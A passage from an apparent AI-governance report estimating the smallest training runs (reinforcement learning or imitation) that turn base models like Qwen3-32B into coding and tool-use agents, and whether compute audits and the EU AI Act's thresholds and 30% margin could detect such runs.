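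Elicitation should also need less compute than teaching. If most of the ability is already in the permitted model, the forbidden run adds little, and a rule aimed at that run takes effect only after most of the ability is in place. The regulator would then need to know how close each permitted model is to being an agent. A suitable measure is what Mao and colleagues call reachability, the highest average score that an allowed set of training methods can give a model within a fixed budget. Two versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic before training. With correct rewards and the same training procedure, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other, so an ordinary test before training would have rated two very different models as equal.

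Some elicitation involves no training run for a compute audit to find. Dettmers, one of the researchers behind the coding agent SERA, describes in a blog post how he improved an openly released 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost nothing on SWE-bench. The model often miscopied function names, so he had the scaffold match each name to the nearest real one, which raised the score to 7%. Closing the command markers that the model left open raised it to 14%, and further repairs raised it to 24%, close to GPT-4o's score at the time.

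Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, and Dettmers says that by the time Qwen3 came out the scaffold was no longer the main obstacle. But his result is still a reason to measure a base model only with a well-repaired scaffold.

### SERA: imitation instead of reinforcement learning

The cheapest known way to make an agent like DeepSWE doesn't use reinforcement learning. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-32B, the same model DeepSWE was trained from, and trained it only to imitate episodes from a stronger model. They worked mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and began with 32 GPUs.

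To make an episode, they show the stronger model, called the teacher, a randomly chosen function in a working codebase and tell it that there is a bug nearby. Usually there isn't one, so the teacher finds something else to improve. It then describes its change in the style of a programmer's request. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to reproduce the change. The group can check the episode by comparing the two results line by line instead of running tests. At the scale they tried, up to 7,400 episodes, a model trained on unchecked episodes did about as well as one trained on checked episodes.

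The model needed little imitation, according to cost estimates that cover both generating the episodes and training on them. The teacher is GLM-4.5-Air, an openly released model. Scores are averages over three random seeds, reported with the standard deviation across seeds, and the GPU-hour figures assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Episodes | SWE-bench Verified | Cost | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
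| 0 | 24.4% | – | – |
| 400 | 33.5 ± 0.8% | $75 | 37 |
| 1,500 | 38.9 ± 1.2% | $280 | 140 |
| 4,200 | 41.8 ± 3.6% | $784 | 392 |
| 7,400 | 44.0 ± 1.2% | $1,382 | 691 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 ± 0.7% | $2,987 | 1,494 |

Trained on about 25,000 episodes from a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, the model reached 49.5%, or 54.2% with twice the context. Shen and colleagues' headline estimate of 40 GPU-days and roughly $2,000 is for matching DeepSWE's 42%, and the 49.5% model would have cost more. The 40 GPU-days equal 960 GPU-hours, about a tenth of DeepSWE's total. Judging by the measured scores, reaching 42% may cost even less than they estimate, between about $800 and $1,400.

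The model learns mainly from the teacher's reasoning. When the group deleted the written reasoning from 4,200 episodes and kept only the commands, the score fell from 41% to 23%, slightly below Qwen3-32B's starting score. They ran that version only once, but the drop is far larger than the usual variation between seeds. The drop also suggests that the model was learning more than the format of the commands, since the shortened episodes still contained many correctly formatted commands.

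The low price does not include what the teacher's developer spent on training. GLM-4.5-Air scores 50.5% under the same conditions, and the best model trained on its general coding episodes came within four points. Shen and colleagues expect a student to exceed its teacher only slightly, so a developer at the frontier, with no stronger model to copy, may still need reinforcement learning. A developer content to stay behind the frontier does not even need to generate episodes, because the group has released 200,000 of them. Estimated from token count, training on 4,200 episodes takes at most 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tenth of the compute for DeepSWE's run.

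SERA's gain may also be narrow. The group tested it only on SWE-bench Verified, and they warn that small changes to the tool format make it much worse. When they connected it to Claude Code, a commercial scaffold, they needed a program to translate between the two formats, and the agent still tried to use a submit command that Claude Code doesn't have. They report no score in a second scaffold, so the result doesn't meet the standard set out earlier for a meaningful gain.

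Still, a tool-only rule that restricted only reinforcement learning would not cover fine-tuning on recorded episodes. A restriction on that fine-tuning would be harder to define, because a developer might use the same kind of data to train a permitted coding assistant.

### Failed runs and weaker starting points

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation doesn't always help. Together AI also tried it on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had already imitated episodes from Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4, with or without written reasoning. None improved after 100 iterations. If those iterations were as large as the ones in the successful run, the four attempts together took about twice its GPU-hours.

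Together AI doesn't explain the failures, but a possible reason comes from Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, in which reinforcement learning keeps every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas imitation keeps only the strategies in the examples. A model that has copied a teacher closely may have too few strategies left for reinforcement learning to select from. The other coding runs fit this pattern loosely. Golubev and colleagues' model, which had imitated only its own successes, gained far more from reinforcement learning than the larger SWE-Master model, which had imitated stronger models. But the SWE-Master model started from a much higher score, which could explain the difference by itself.

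The choice of tasks also mattered. Together AI saw only limited gains when it trained on two other collections, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, where often every attempt at a task failed. Some of those tasks may have been impossible rather than hard. Zhang and colleagues drew their training set from a group of SWE-Gym tasks, 54% of which Qwen3.5-9B never solved. Most of the never-solved tasks in the training set had a test that a correct fix could fail. DeepSWE therefore depended on its training collection, R2E-Gym, which other researchers had built and which happened to suit the model.

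Together AI also got little improvement from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode turned off, and suggests that the model may have been too weak without it. Pu and colleagues later improved Qwen3.5-9B by 16.6 points with reasoning turned off, so the setting isn't always an obstacle. The failures are weak evidence against the idea that almost any training would have improved Qwen3-32B, the way random rewards improved the mathematics model. The evidence is weak because groups in which every attempt fails don't change the weights at all.

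Weak models have the most trouble learning by reinforcement, but even a model too weak for GRPO can still learn by imitating a stronger one. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, an agent trained from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning solved 9.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained from the same model to imitate a stronger model solved 31.7%.

This matters for a developer that has obeyed a tool-only rule, because its models would answer questions and write code but would have had little or no training in multi-step tasks. Most of the runs described so far started from models that were better prepared for such tasks. Shen and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B over the older Qwen2.5 because it was better at calling tools. Golubev and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model but had to fine-tune it before reinforcement learning. The closest case to a tool-only starting point is the 7-billion-parameter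 search agent that Jin and colleagues trained from a model without instruction tuning. It outperformed the version trained from an instruction-tuned model, but each of its episodes involved only a few searches.

The clearest evidence that earlier training matters comes from OLMo-2, although only for arithmetic. Mao and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on versions of the model from different points in its training. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards helped but random ones did little. Random rewards produced large gains only once the model had entered mid-training, when developers train it on a smaller, selected dataset with more task-focused material.

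That last change took very little training. The group compared the model at the end of pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens, with a version trained on only five billion more tokens, from mid-training. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. When the later version had generated the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Training on the extra five billion tokens took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly as much as the smaller AppWorld run by token count.

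A tool-only developer would probably have put its models through mid-training on mathematics and code, which no proposed rule of this kind forbids. No one knows whether that also prepares a model to become an agent. One test would be to train two versions of the same model, one with multi-step episodes in its earlier training and one without, and then train both on DeepSWE's tasks with its method. Until then, the GPU-hours in the published runs apply only to base models like Qwen3. A developer starting from a true tool model might need more compute, or might first need to train the model to imitate someone else's agent.

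## Estimating the smallest sufficient run

The compute floor is the least compute that yields a given gain from a given base model with known methods. Every successful run puts an upper limit on it. DeepSWE gained 19 points in 9,216 GPU-hours, so a 19-point gain from Qwen3-32B takes no more than that. Lower limits are much harder to find, because developers rarely repeat a successful run at a fraction of its size to see where it stops working. A curve that relates compute to performance could help estimate them, but the most thorough one available comes from mathematics problems rather than agent tasks.

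### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows over a reinforcement-learning run. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 answers to each, and plotted the share of correct answers against the GPU-hours used so far. They call their best combination of existing techniques ScaleRL. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

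R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the compute used so far, here in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the share of correct answers at that point.
- R₀ is the share before the run.
- A is the ceiling that the share would approach with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the run has achieved half of its eventual gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

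The curve predicts long runs well. The group fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the next 50,000 followed the prediction closely. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceilings agreed to within two percentage points. The largest run levelled off near 65% accuracy, whereas a power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted that it would eventually reach 100%.

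### Solving for compute

To find the compute needed for a gain g, set R(C) − R₀ equal to g and solve for C:

C = Cmid × (g ÷ (A − R₀ − g))^(1/B)

Suppose a run could eventually add 25 points (A − R₀ = 0.25) and B = 1. A 5-point gain then takes a quarter of Cmid (0.05 ÷ 0.20), and a 10-point gain takes two thirds (0.10 ÷ 0.15). The table extends the example and adds the values for the standard ScaleRL run, which had a B of 1.92 and a Cmid of 2,542 GPU-hours.

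| Gain, out of a possible 25 points | Share of the possible gain | Compute if B = 1 | Compute if B = 1.92 | GPU-hours in the ScaleRL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0.25 × Cmid | 0.49 × Cmid | 1,230 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.67 × Cmid | 0.81 × Cmid | 2,060 |
| 12.5 | 50% | 1 × Cmid | 1 × Cmid | 2,540 |
| 20 | 80% | 4 × Cmid | 2.1 × Cmid | 5,230 |
| 24 | 96% | 24 × Cmid | 5.2 × Cmid | 13,300 |

The first 5 points cost about 1,230 GPU-hours, while going from 20 points to 24 costs another 8,100.

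The compute needed for a small gain doesn't depend much on the ceiling. If the run could add at most 20 points instead of 25, with the same Cmid and B = 1, a 5-point gain would take a third of Cmid rather than a quarter. This helps because the ceiling is hard to estimate from short runs. Cheng and colleagues fitted both this curve and a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, to the first 200 steps of their runs. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the group extended training to 350 steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run that also included coding problems levelled off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores better than scores on coding and planning.

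### Why the curve fits small agentic runs poorly

Khatri and colleagues generally start their fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours. Many of the small agentic runs ended before that point. The smaller AppWorld run took about 670 GPU-hours, and the runs on Qwen3.5-9B took at most 401. The gap in compute is wider than the gap in GPU-hours, because the ScaleRL experiments used GB200s, which have more than twice the peak speed of an H100. At 768 answers per step, 1,500 GPU-hours correspond to about 768,000 answers. The largest of the coding and AppWorld runs with a complete count had about 266,000 episodes, so all of those runs fall in the part of training that the fits leave out.

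In that early part, Khatri and colleagues saw the reward rise rapidly and almost in a straight line. But their fitted curve is nearly flat at the start when B is close to 2, so solving it for a small gain probably overestimates the compute needed. Agents can also improve quickly at the start. *ProRL Agent* (2026), which describes a training system for multi-step agents, reports that one agent's mean reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.65 in 60 steps. This reward was measured during training, however, and scores on unfamiliar tasks may rise less.

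The curve also leaves out the compute used to prepare the model. Before reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Based on the token count, this took 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost twice as much as DeepSWE's whole run.

More fundamentally, the group studied only single answers to mathematics and coding problems and left agents to future work. The closest equivalent for agents uses imitation learning. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) fitted curves to 849 models trained on recorded episodes and tested them on the runs with the most compute. A curve based only on the quantity of data had an average error of 0.17 on a normalized score. Adding the composition of the data, such as the number of applications and of tasks in each, cut the error to 0.03. If the same is true of reinforcement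 learning, no single value of Cmid will apply to agents in general, because two runs of equal size could have very different results depending on their tasks.

### Larger base models

A larger base model can need less reinforcement learning to reach a given score. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. With a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model, and its fitted ceiling was 71% compared with 64.5%.

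The factor of six probably overstates the saving for a small gain. It is measured against the smaller model's final score, and most of that model's run was on the flat part of its curve. According to the fitted values, the smaller model had 90% of its eventual gain after about 40,000 GPU-hours and needed the other 60,000 to reach 98%. Stopping at 90% would have saved more than half the compute without changing models. The comparison also excludes pre-training, which takes more compute for a larger model. That doesn't matter to someone who downloads the model, but part of their saving comes from compute that other people have already used.

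The evidence for agents is mixed. Training Wu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter agent took twice as many GPU-hours as training their 14-billion-parameter one, and the larger agent gained slightly less, measured from approximate starting scores. In the SA-SWE-32B project, the larger model gained far more than the smaller one, but the two were trained in separate runs that may have differed in other ways. Neither comparison shows a sixfold saving.

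### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices (this B is unrelated to the steepness above). If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the thinnest possible, B and A together contain 8,192.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in reinforcement learning on mathematics, rank-1 updates to Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak performance as training all the weights when learning rates were well chosen. A larger test on Qwen3-8B gave similar results. The company, which sells fine-tuning tools, attributes this to how little information a reward carries. Each answer earns one score, worth about one bit, so a run with 320,000 answers provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update to the Llama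 model has three million adjustable numbers in which to store them.

Low-rank training skips most of the calculation of weight changes, which reduces the arithmetic of each training pass by about a third. Generating the episodes takes the same compute as before, so the total in the earlier estimate falls from eight FLOP per parameter per token to about six. The effect on GPU-hours is smaller. Updating the weights took roughly 570 of DeepSWE's 9,216 GPU-hours, so saving a third of that would have shortened the run by about 2%.

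Low-rank training mainly saves memory, so it lowers the number of chips a run needs at once far more than it lowers the minimum GPU-hours. According to Thinking Machines Lab, training all the weights usually requires about ten times as many chips as generating text with the same model, while low-rank training requires only slightly more than generation. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used the method to train a reasoning model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to train all the model's weights.

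Thinking Machines Lab tested reinforcement learning only on mathematics, so the claim that low-rank training matches full training for agents is a prediction. It is reasonable because a longer episode with one pass-or-fail reward still conveys at most one bit. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) applies low-rank updates to agents and finds that training a model to reason and use tools at the same time makes the two skills interfere. Low-rank training may therefore need adjusting before it works as well for agents.

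### Fewer tasks and better rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* showed that training on very few tasks can work for agents, using just 24 AppWorld scenarios. The agent scored 72.6% but was less consistent than that suggests, since Pu and colleagues list it as solving all three versions of a task in only 53.6% of the test scenarios.

Training on few tasks doesn't necessarily take little compute. Pu and colleagues' full AppWorld run used 90 tasks but 259,200 episodes, while DeepSWE used 4,500 tasks and only 102,400 episodes. Using fewer tasks mainly reduces the work of building environments and tests, which can be the harder part for a newcomer.

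Better rewards have had modest effects so far. Accurate tests added about 2.4 points to the score of Zhang and colleagues' agent, and Wu and colleagues' more detailed reward may have cut training time by about a fifth. Pu and colleagues doubt that agents need more detailed rewards. They argue that other groups' agents stopped improving with pass-or-fail rewards because of two failures in common training practice.

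Corrections to the training software can matter as much as the reward. In one of Khatri and colleagues' early recipes, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Once someone publishes such a correction, it becomes a known method, so the floor for a given base model can fall even if nobody invents a new algorithm.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning is inefficient

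The small runs are hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to train a model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues for this view in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord estimates that in pre-training, each token provides up to 16 bits of information early on and about three bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model receives at most one bit per completed episode, and even less if it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, because the result is then predictable. If an episode takes a million tokens, reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

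By the same reasoning, DeepSWE's 102,400 episodes supplied at most 102,400 bits, or about 13 kilobytes. Pre-training on the same three billion tokens would have supplied about 90,000 times as much. The run on Qwen3.5-9B that gained 5.4 points supplied at most 1.3 kilobytes, which is less than a page of text. That little information could hardly teach a model to program, but it could be enough to make a model that already programs rely more on the approaches that work, which fits the evidence for elicitation.

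Ord warns against reading too much into these limits. A model may not absorb all the information available, partial rewards can supply more than one bit, and a bit about whether a task succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a forum comment.

Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is about returns to scale and uses the slopes of charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. Giving a model 100 times as much compute when answering raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same rise from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. The evidence for agents is less direct. On SWE-bench, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to do equally well. This fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning, but Ord has to assume that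 figure. He notes that other companies keep such data confidential.

Frontier developers have nevertheless used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's roughly 100,000 GPU-hours were only 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. According to Ord, a chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that reinforcement learning had reached about the same scale as pre-training. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, enough to supply all of DeepSWE's GPU-hours in less than three minutes.

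Ord wrote in November 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million times while at most doubling their total training costs, because they had started from so little. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5. He therefore expected one or two more jumps before developers could no longer scale it cheaply.

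### How early gains can be cheap and later ones expensive

Ord's slope is compatible with the small runs. A rise of 60 points for 10,000 times the compute is 15 points for every tenfold increase. If 1,000 GPU-hours of training bring a model to 35%, reaching 50% takes 10,000 GPU-hours in total, 65% takes 100,000, and 80% takes a million. The first 15-point gain therefore takes 9,000 more GPU-hours, and the last takes 900,000 more. A frontier developer has already made the gains that take little compute, while someone training an open model on a new kind of task may still have all of them ahead.

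The slope also can't predict how much compute the first gain requires. It measures how much performance improves when compute grows by some factor, and a run that starts from zero has no earlier amount to multiply.

Frontier developers have other reasons to use more compute. They train on longer tasks, and a pass-or-fail result takes over thirty times as many tokens in a million-token episode as in a 30,000-token one. They also choose training recipes that give the highest final score. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of answers per step from 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but the first fifth of the eventual gain took nearly four times as many GPU-hours. A developer who wants only a modest improvement has no reason to use the larger number.

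Some of the compute also moves from training to each task the user later runs, and a compute floor for training doesn't include it. Ord calculates that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, about 30 times longer in one case, which training had made worthwhile. In a smaller example, the AppWorld agent gained 11.5 points on the challenge set from a doubled turn limit.

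Ord's main doubt about reinforcement learning, which bears directly on a tool-only rule, is that it may teach narrow skills in depth but add little general ability. He gives the example of DeepMind's game-playing systems, which learned one Atari game and usually got worse at learning another. He offers this as a hypothesis, and we can't tell from the small runs whether it is right, because no tests of transfer between tools were reported.

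### The estimated floor

The table gives estimates for three base models. The lower figures for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B are calculations, and nobody has reported a training run that small.

| Base model | Gain in pass@1 | Method | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, from about 24% | reinforcement learning | 2,000–4,600 H100-hours |
| Qwen3-32B | the same | imitating a stronger open model | 140–390 GPU-hours |
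| Qwen3-14B | 20 points on AppWorld's normal set, from about 23% | reinforcement learning | 180–670 GPU-hours |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, from about 57% | reinforcement learning | at most 400 MI355X-hours, or about 1,000 H100-hours |

For Qwen3-32B, the upper figure is the inferred size of Cao and colleagues' run, which gained 15 points. The lower figure comes from the roughly 2,700 GPU-hours that DeepSWE's chips spent generating episodes and updating weights. If the gain had grown evenly over the run, 15 of its 19 points would have taken about 2,100 of those hours. Early points usually come faster, so the true minimum may be lower. But DeepSWE is the only one of these agents whose gain has also been shown in a second scaffold, so the best-supported upper limit for a gain that meets the full standard set out earlier is still 9,216 GPU-hours.

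For Qwen3-14B, the upper figure comes from the smaller AppWorld run, which gained 40 points, twice the table's 20-point threshold. The ScaleRL formula gives a rough estimate of how much less compute would be enough. Suppose the two AppWorld runs lie on one curve that starts at 22.8%, passes through 63.1% at 670 GPU-hours and reaches 79.5% at 2,690. With B = 1, that curve has a Cmid of about 420 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 88%, and a 20-point gain takes about 180 GPU-hours. With B = 2, the same gain takes about 320. Two points can't establish a curve, and these runs differed in the number of attempts per task rather than in length, so this only suggests that the smallest sufficient run takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

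Some ordinary academic work uses a similar amount of compute. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) trained agents in about 20 hours per run on one eight-GPU server, or about 160 GPU-hours.

These estimates are all for specialists. If a general agent needed ten skills, each needing as much compute as the smaller AppWorld run or Cao and colleagues' coding run, and nothing carried over between them, the total would be roughly 7,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours. Training the skills together might take less. When Khatri and colleagues added coding problems to their mathematics run, the compute needed for half of the mathematics gain rose by only 14%, from 2,542 to 2,896 GPU-hours. But the interference between reasoning and tool use suggests that training skills together might take more, so the compute needed to add skills is the least certain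 part of the estimate.

The floor also assumes that the developer already knows how to set up the run. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter coding agents in runs of about 4,100 H100-hours, close to the upper estimate for Qwen3-32B. Comparing six values of a single setting took six such runs, or about 24,600 H100-hours.

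## Setting the run against the error of a compute audit

An undeclared run adds to the total that an inspector measures, but not to the total that the developer declares. Let R be the size of the run, T the developer's total and e the audit error as a share of that total. The run is invisible in the totals when

R < e × T

The inspector who counted 1.03 million GPU-hours against a declared one million had a 3% error, or 30,000 GPU-hours. DeepSWE's run took 9,216 GPU-hours, so three runs of that size would fit within the error.

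The inequality makes the boundary look sharper than it is. Suppose honest differences between the two totals have a standard deviation s, and the inspector investigates any excess above 2s. About 2% of honest developers would then face an investigation. An undeclared run of exactly 2s would trigger one only half the time, because the honest error is as likely to offset part of the run as to add to it. A run would have to be at least 4s for the inspector to have a 98% chance of catching it. If e is the level that triggers an investigation, the inspector would catch a run slightly larger than e × T only slightly more than half the time.

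### The Commission's 30% margin

No government has published a tolerance for this kind of inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looked at compute thresholds in three jurisdictions, including the European Union and the United States, and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

The nearest official number comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. A developer may use any method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines justify this margin by noting that some developers have to estimate a model's compute before they have finished training it. Developers must also document their assumptions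 and uncertainties.

This margin applies to a developer's reported estimate for one model. It doesn't entitle anyone to leave 30% of their computing unexplained in an inspection, and an inspector with access to job logs should be able to achieve a smaller error. But 30% is a reasonable starting point because it is the only figure in a real rule.

The table applies it to DeepSWE's run, using the earlier counts of 10²² FLOP from hardware and 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP from tokens.

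| Developer's total (FLOP) | 30% margin (FLOP) | Margin as a multiple of the hardware count | Margin as a multiple of the token count | Audit error that would just reveal the hardware count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²² | 10²² | 1 | 12 | 30% |
| 10²³ | 3 × 10²² | 3 | 38 | 10% |
| 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | 30 | 375 | 1% |
| 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 300 | 3,750 | 0.1% |

By hardware count, the run would show up in an audit only if the developer's total compute were below about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that total, the run would make up almost a third of the developer's compute. By token count, the total would have to be below 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The bottom row is roughly the compute for one large model, and a big company's yearly total could be far larger. *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP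 each by 2025.

A developer that mostly pre-trains would declare about the same total compute whether it counted by chips or by tokens, but its agentic run would measure only a twelfth as large by tokens. An audit based on tokens would therefore need to be about twelve times as precise to notice the run.

A large gap can also arise without any error, because the guidelines don't require developers to count all the compute they use. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments in generating synthetic data, exploratory research that yields only knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, which arguably excludes the compute used to generate episodes.

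These exclusions make sense for deciding which models need closer regulation, but they would make the declarations a poor basis for auditing a whole data centre, since research can take more compute than the final run. An inspector who subtracted the declared compute from the chips' total would be left with a large remainder, most of it legitimate.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the AI Act's guidelines, people who train an existing model further normally take on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

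The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. The same modification could therefore exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change the model significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level.

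DeepSWE's run falls far short of the threshold. Even the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is more than three times the run's hardware count. The actual threshold for Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE's base model, is probably much higher. The guidelines give an example of a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3-32B was trained on as many tokens, its pre-training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is about 240 times DeepSWE's hardware count. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's much larger run would also fall short. Its hardware count of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP is about a ninth of the threshold for a modification of DeepSeek-V3.

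Compute is only an indicator of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could in principle find such a change after a smaller run. But DeepSWE nearly doubled its base model's score on SWE-bench Verified with, on these assumptions, about 0.14% of the original compute, so one third of the original compute is a very high threshold for agentic training.

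The consequences are also mild compared with those of a tool-only rule. Someone who crosses the threshold must document the modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, they must also notify the European Commission and take on the duties that come with that classification. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most people who fine-tune models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its power to impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

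### Errors that shrink and errors that don't

The best reply to the table is that a developer's total is the sum of many jobs, and that errors in separate jobs partly cancel. If N jobs are the same size and each estimate has an independent error e, the error in the total is

e ÷ √N

With 1,000 equal jobs and a 30% error in each, the total is off by only about 1%. At a total of 10²⁴ FLOP, that error is roughly the size of the DeepSWE run as measured by hardware count, but at 10²⁵ FLOP it is 10²³, or ten times the run. Reducing the error to 0.1%, about the size of the run, would take 90,000 equal jobs, because the number of jobs has to grow with the square of the precision required. If the run is measured by token count instead, it is smaller, and reducing the error to its size would take about 14 million equal jobs.

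Jobs are rarely equal in size, and one large job limits how much the errors can cancel. Suppose a single pre-training run accounts for half of a developer's compute and 1,000 small jobs account for the rest. A 30% error in the large run makes the total wrong by 15%, even if the small jobs' errors cancel completely. In general, the error in the total is e multiplied by the square root of the sum of the jobs' squared shares of compute, and the largest job dominates that sum.

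The more serious objection is that many errors aren't independent. A hardware count depends on utilization, for which people often assume a single value. Both of the guidelines' worked examples of this method assume 50%. If a developer used 50% for every job when the true average was 45%, every estimate would be 11% too high, and so would the total, however many jobs it included.

The model report *Thomson* (2026), for example, declares the training compute of several language models using the Commission's hardware formula. For one pair, the developers measured utilization while training the small model and applied the results to the large one. This is a sensible method, and better than assuming a round number, but any difference between the two models' true utilization leads directly to an error in the large model's compute figure.

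In the same report, each reinforcement-learning stage used an extra 32 B200 chips to run a language model that scored the answers. *Thomson* counts those chips as a separate block of hardware for the whole stage. A B200 has more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so these 32 chips have more capacity than the 64 H100s that trained DeepSWE. A developer who forgot to declare a supporting job like this one could create a discrepancy as large as an agentic run of the same length.

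Combining the two kinds of error shows which one matters:

total error = √(shared error² + independent error² ÷ N)

With a shared error of 5% and an independent error of 30% per job, the total error is 5.1% for 1,000 equal jobs and 5.0% for a million. At a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, the shared error would have to be below 0.1% for the audit to detect DeepSWE's run, even with no independent error.

An inspector can reduce a shared error by sampling the utilization of a few hundred jobs and, if the assumed 50% was wrong, correcting the whole account. It would be simpler for the developer and the inspector to compare chips and hours directly. If both multiply these by the same wrong utilization, the error affects both totals equally and mostly drops out of the comparison anyway.

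### Counting chip time

An audit of chip time checks how many chips the developer has and what each was assigned to do, hour by hour. It avoids arguments about utilization and numerical precision. It also suits agentic runs, because it counts the hours chips spend waiting.

The table shows how long different clusters would take to complete DeepSWE's run and the smaller AppWorld run, which used about 670 GPU-hours. I assume the runs would be equally efficient on any number of chips. The third column compares DeepSWE's run with all the GPU-hours in a 90-day quarter.

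| Chips in the cluster | Time to supply DeepSWE's run | Share of a quarter's GPU-hours | Time to supply the smaller AppWorld run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.5 minutes | 0.004% | 24 seconds |
| 1,000 | 9.2 hours | 0.43% | 40 minutes |
| 64 | 6 days | 6.7% | 10 hours |
| 16 | 24 days | 27% | 42 hours |

A compute audit works well for a small operator. A quarterly audit accurate to 1% would detect DeepSWE's run on any cluster with fewer than about 430 chips, and one accurate to 0.1% would detect it on clusters of up to about 4,300. The developer of a 100,000-chip cluster would have to account for its chips to within about 40 GPU-hours in every million, which seems unrealistic. If one chip in a thousand sat idle while the log listed it as busy, the log would overstate the cluster's use by 216,000 GPU-hours in a quarter, or 23 times DeepSWE's run.

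Daily accounting would make the run easier to find than quarterly accounting, but only if the daily logs are accurate enough. The run used 64 chips for six days, which would be 0.064% of a 100,000-chip cluster's output on each of those days, compared with 0.004% of its output over a quarter. If all 9,216 GPU-hours had been used on one day, they would be 0.4% of that day's output. Spread over six days, the run is harder to detect, because a crash or a maintenance window can easily affect more than 64 chips.

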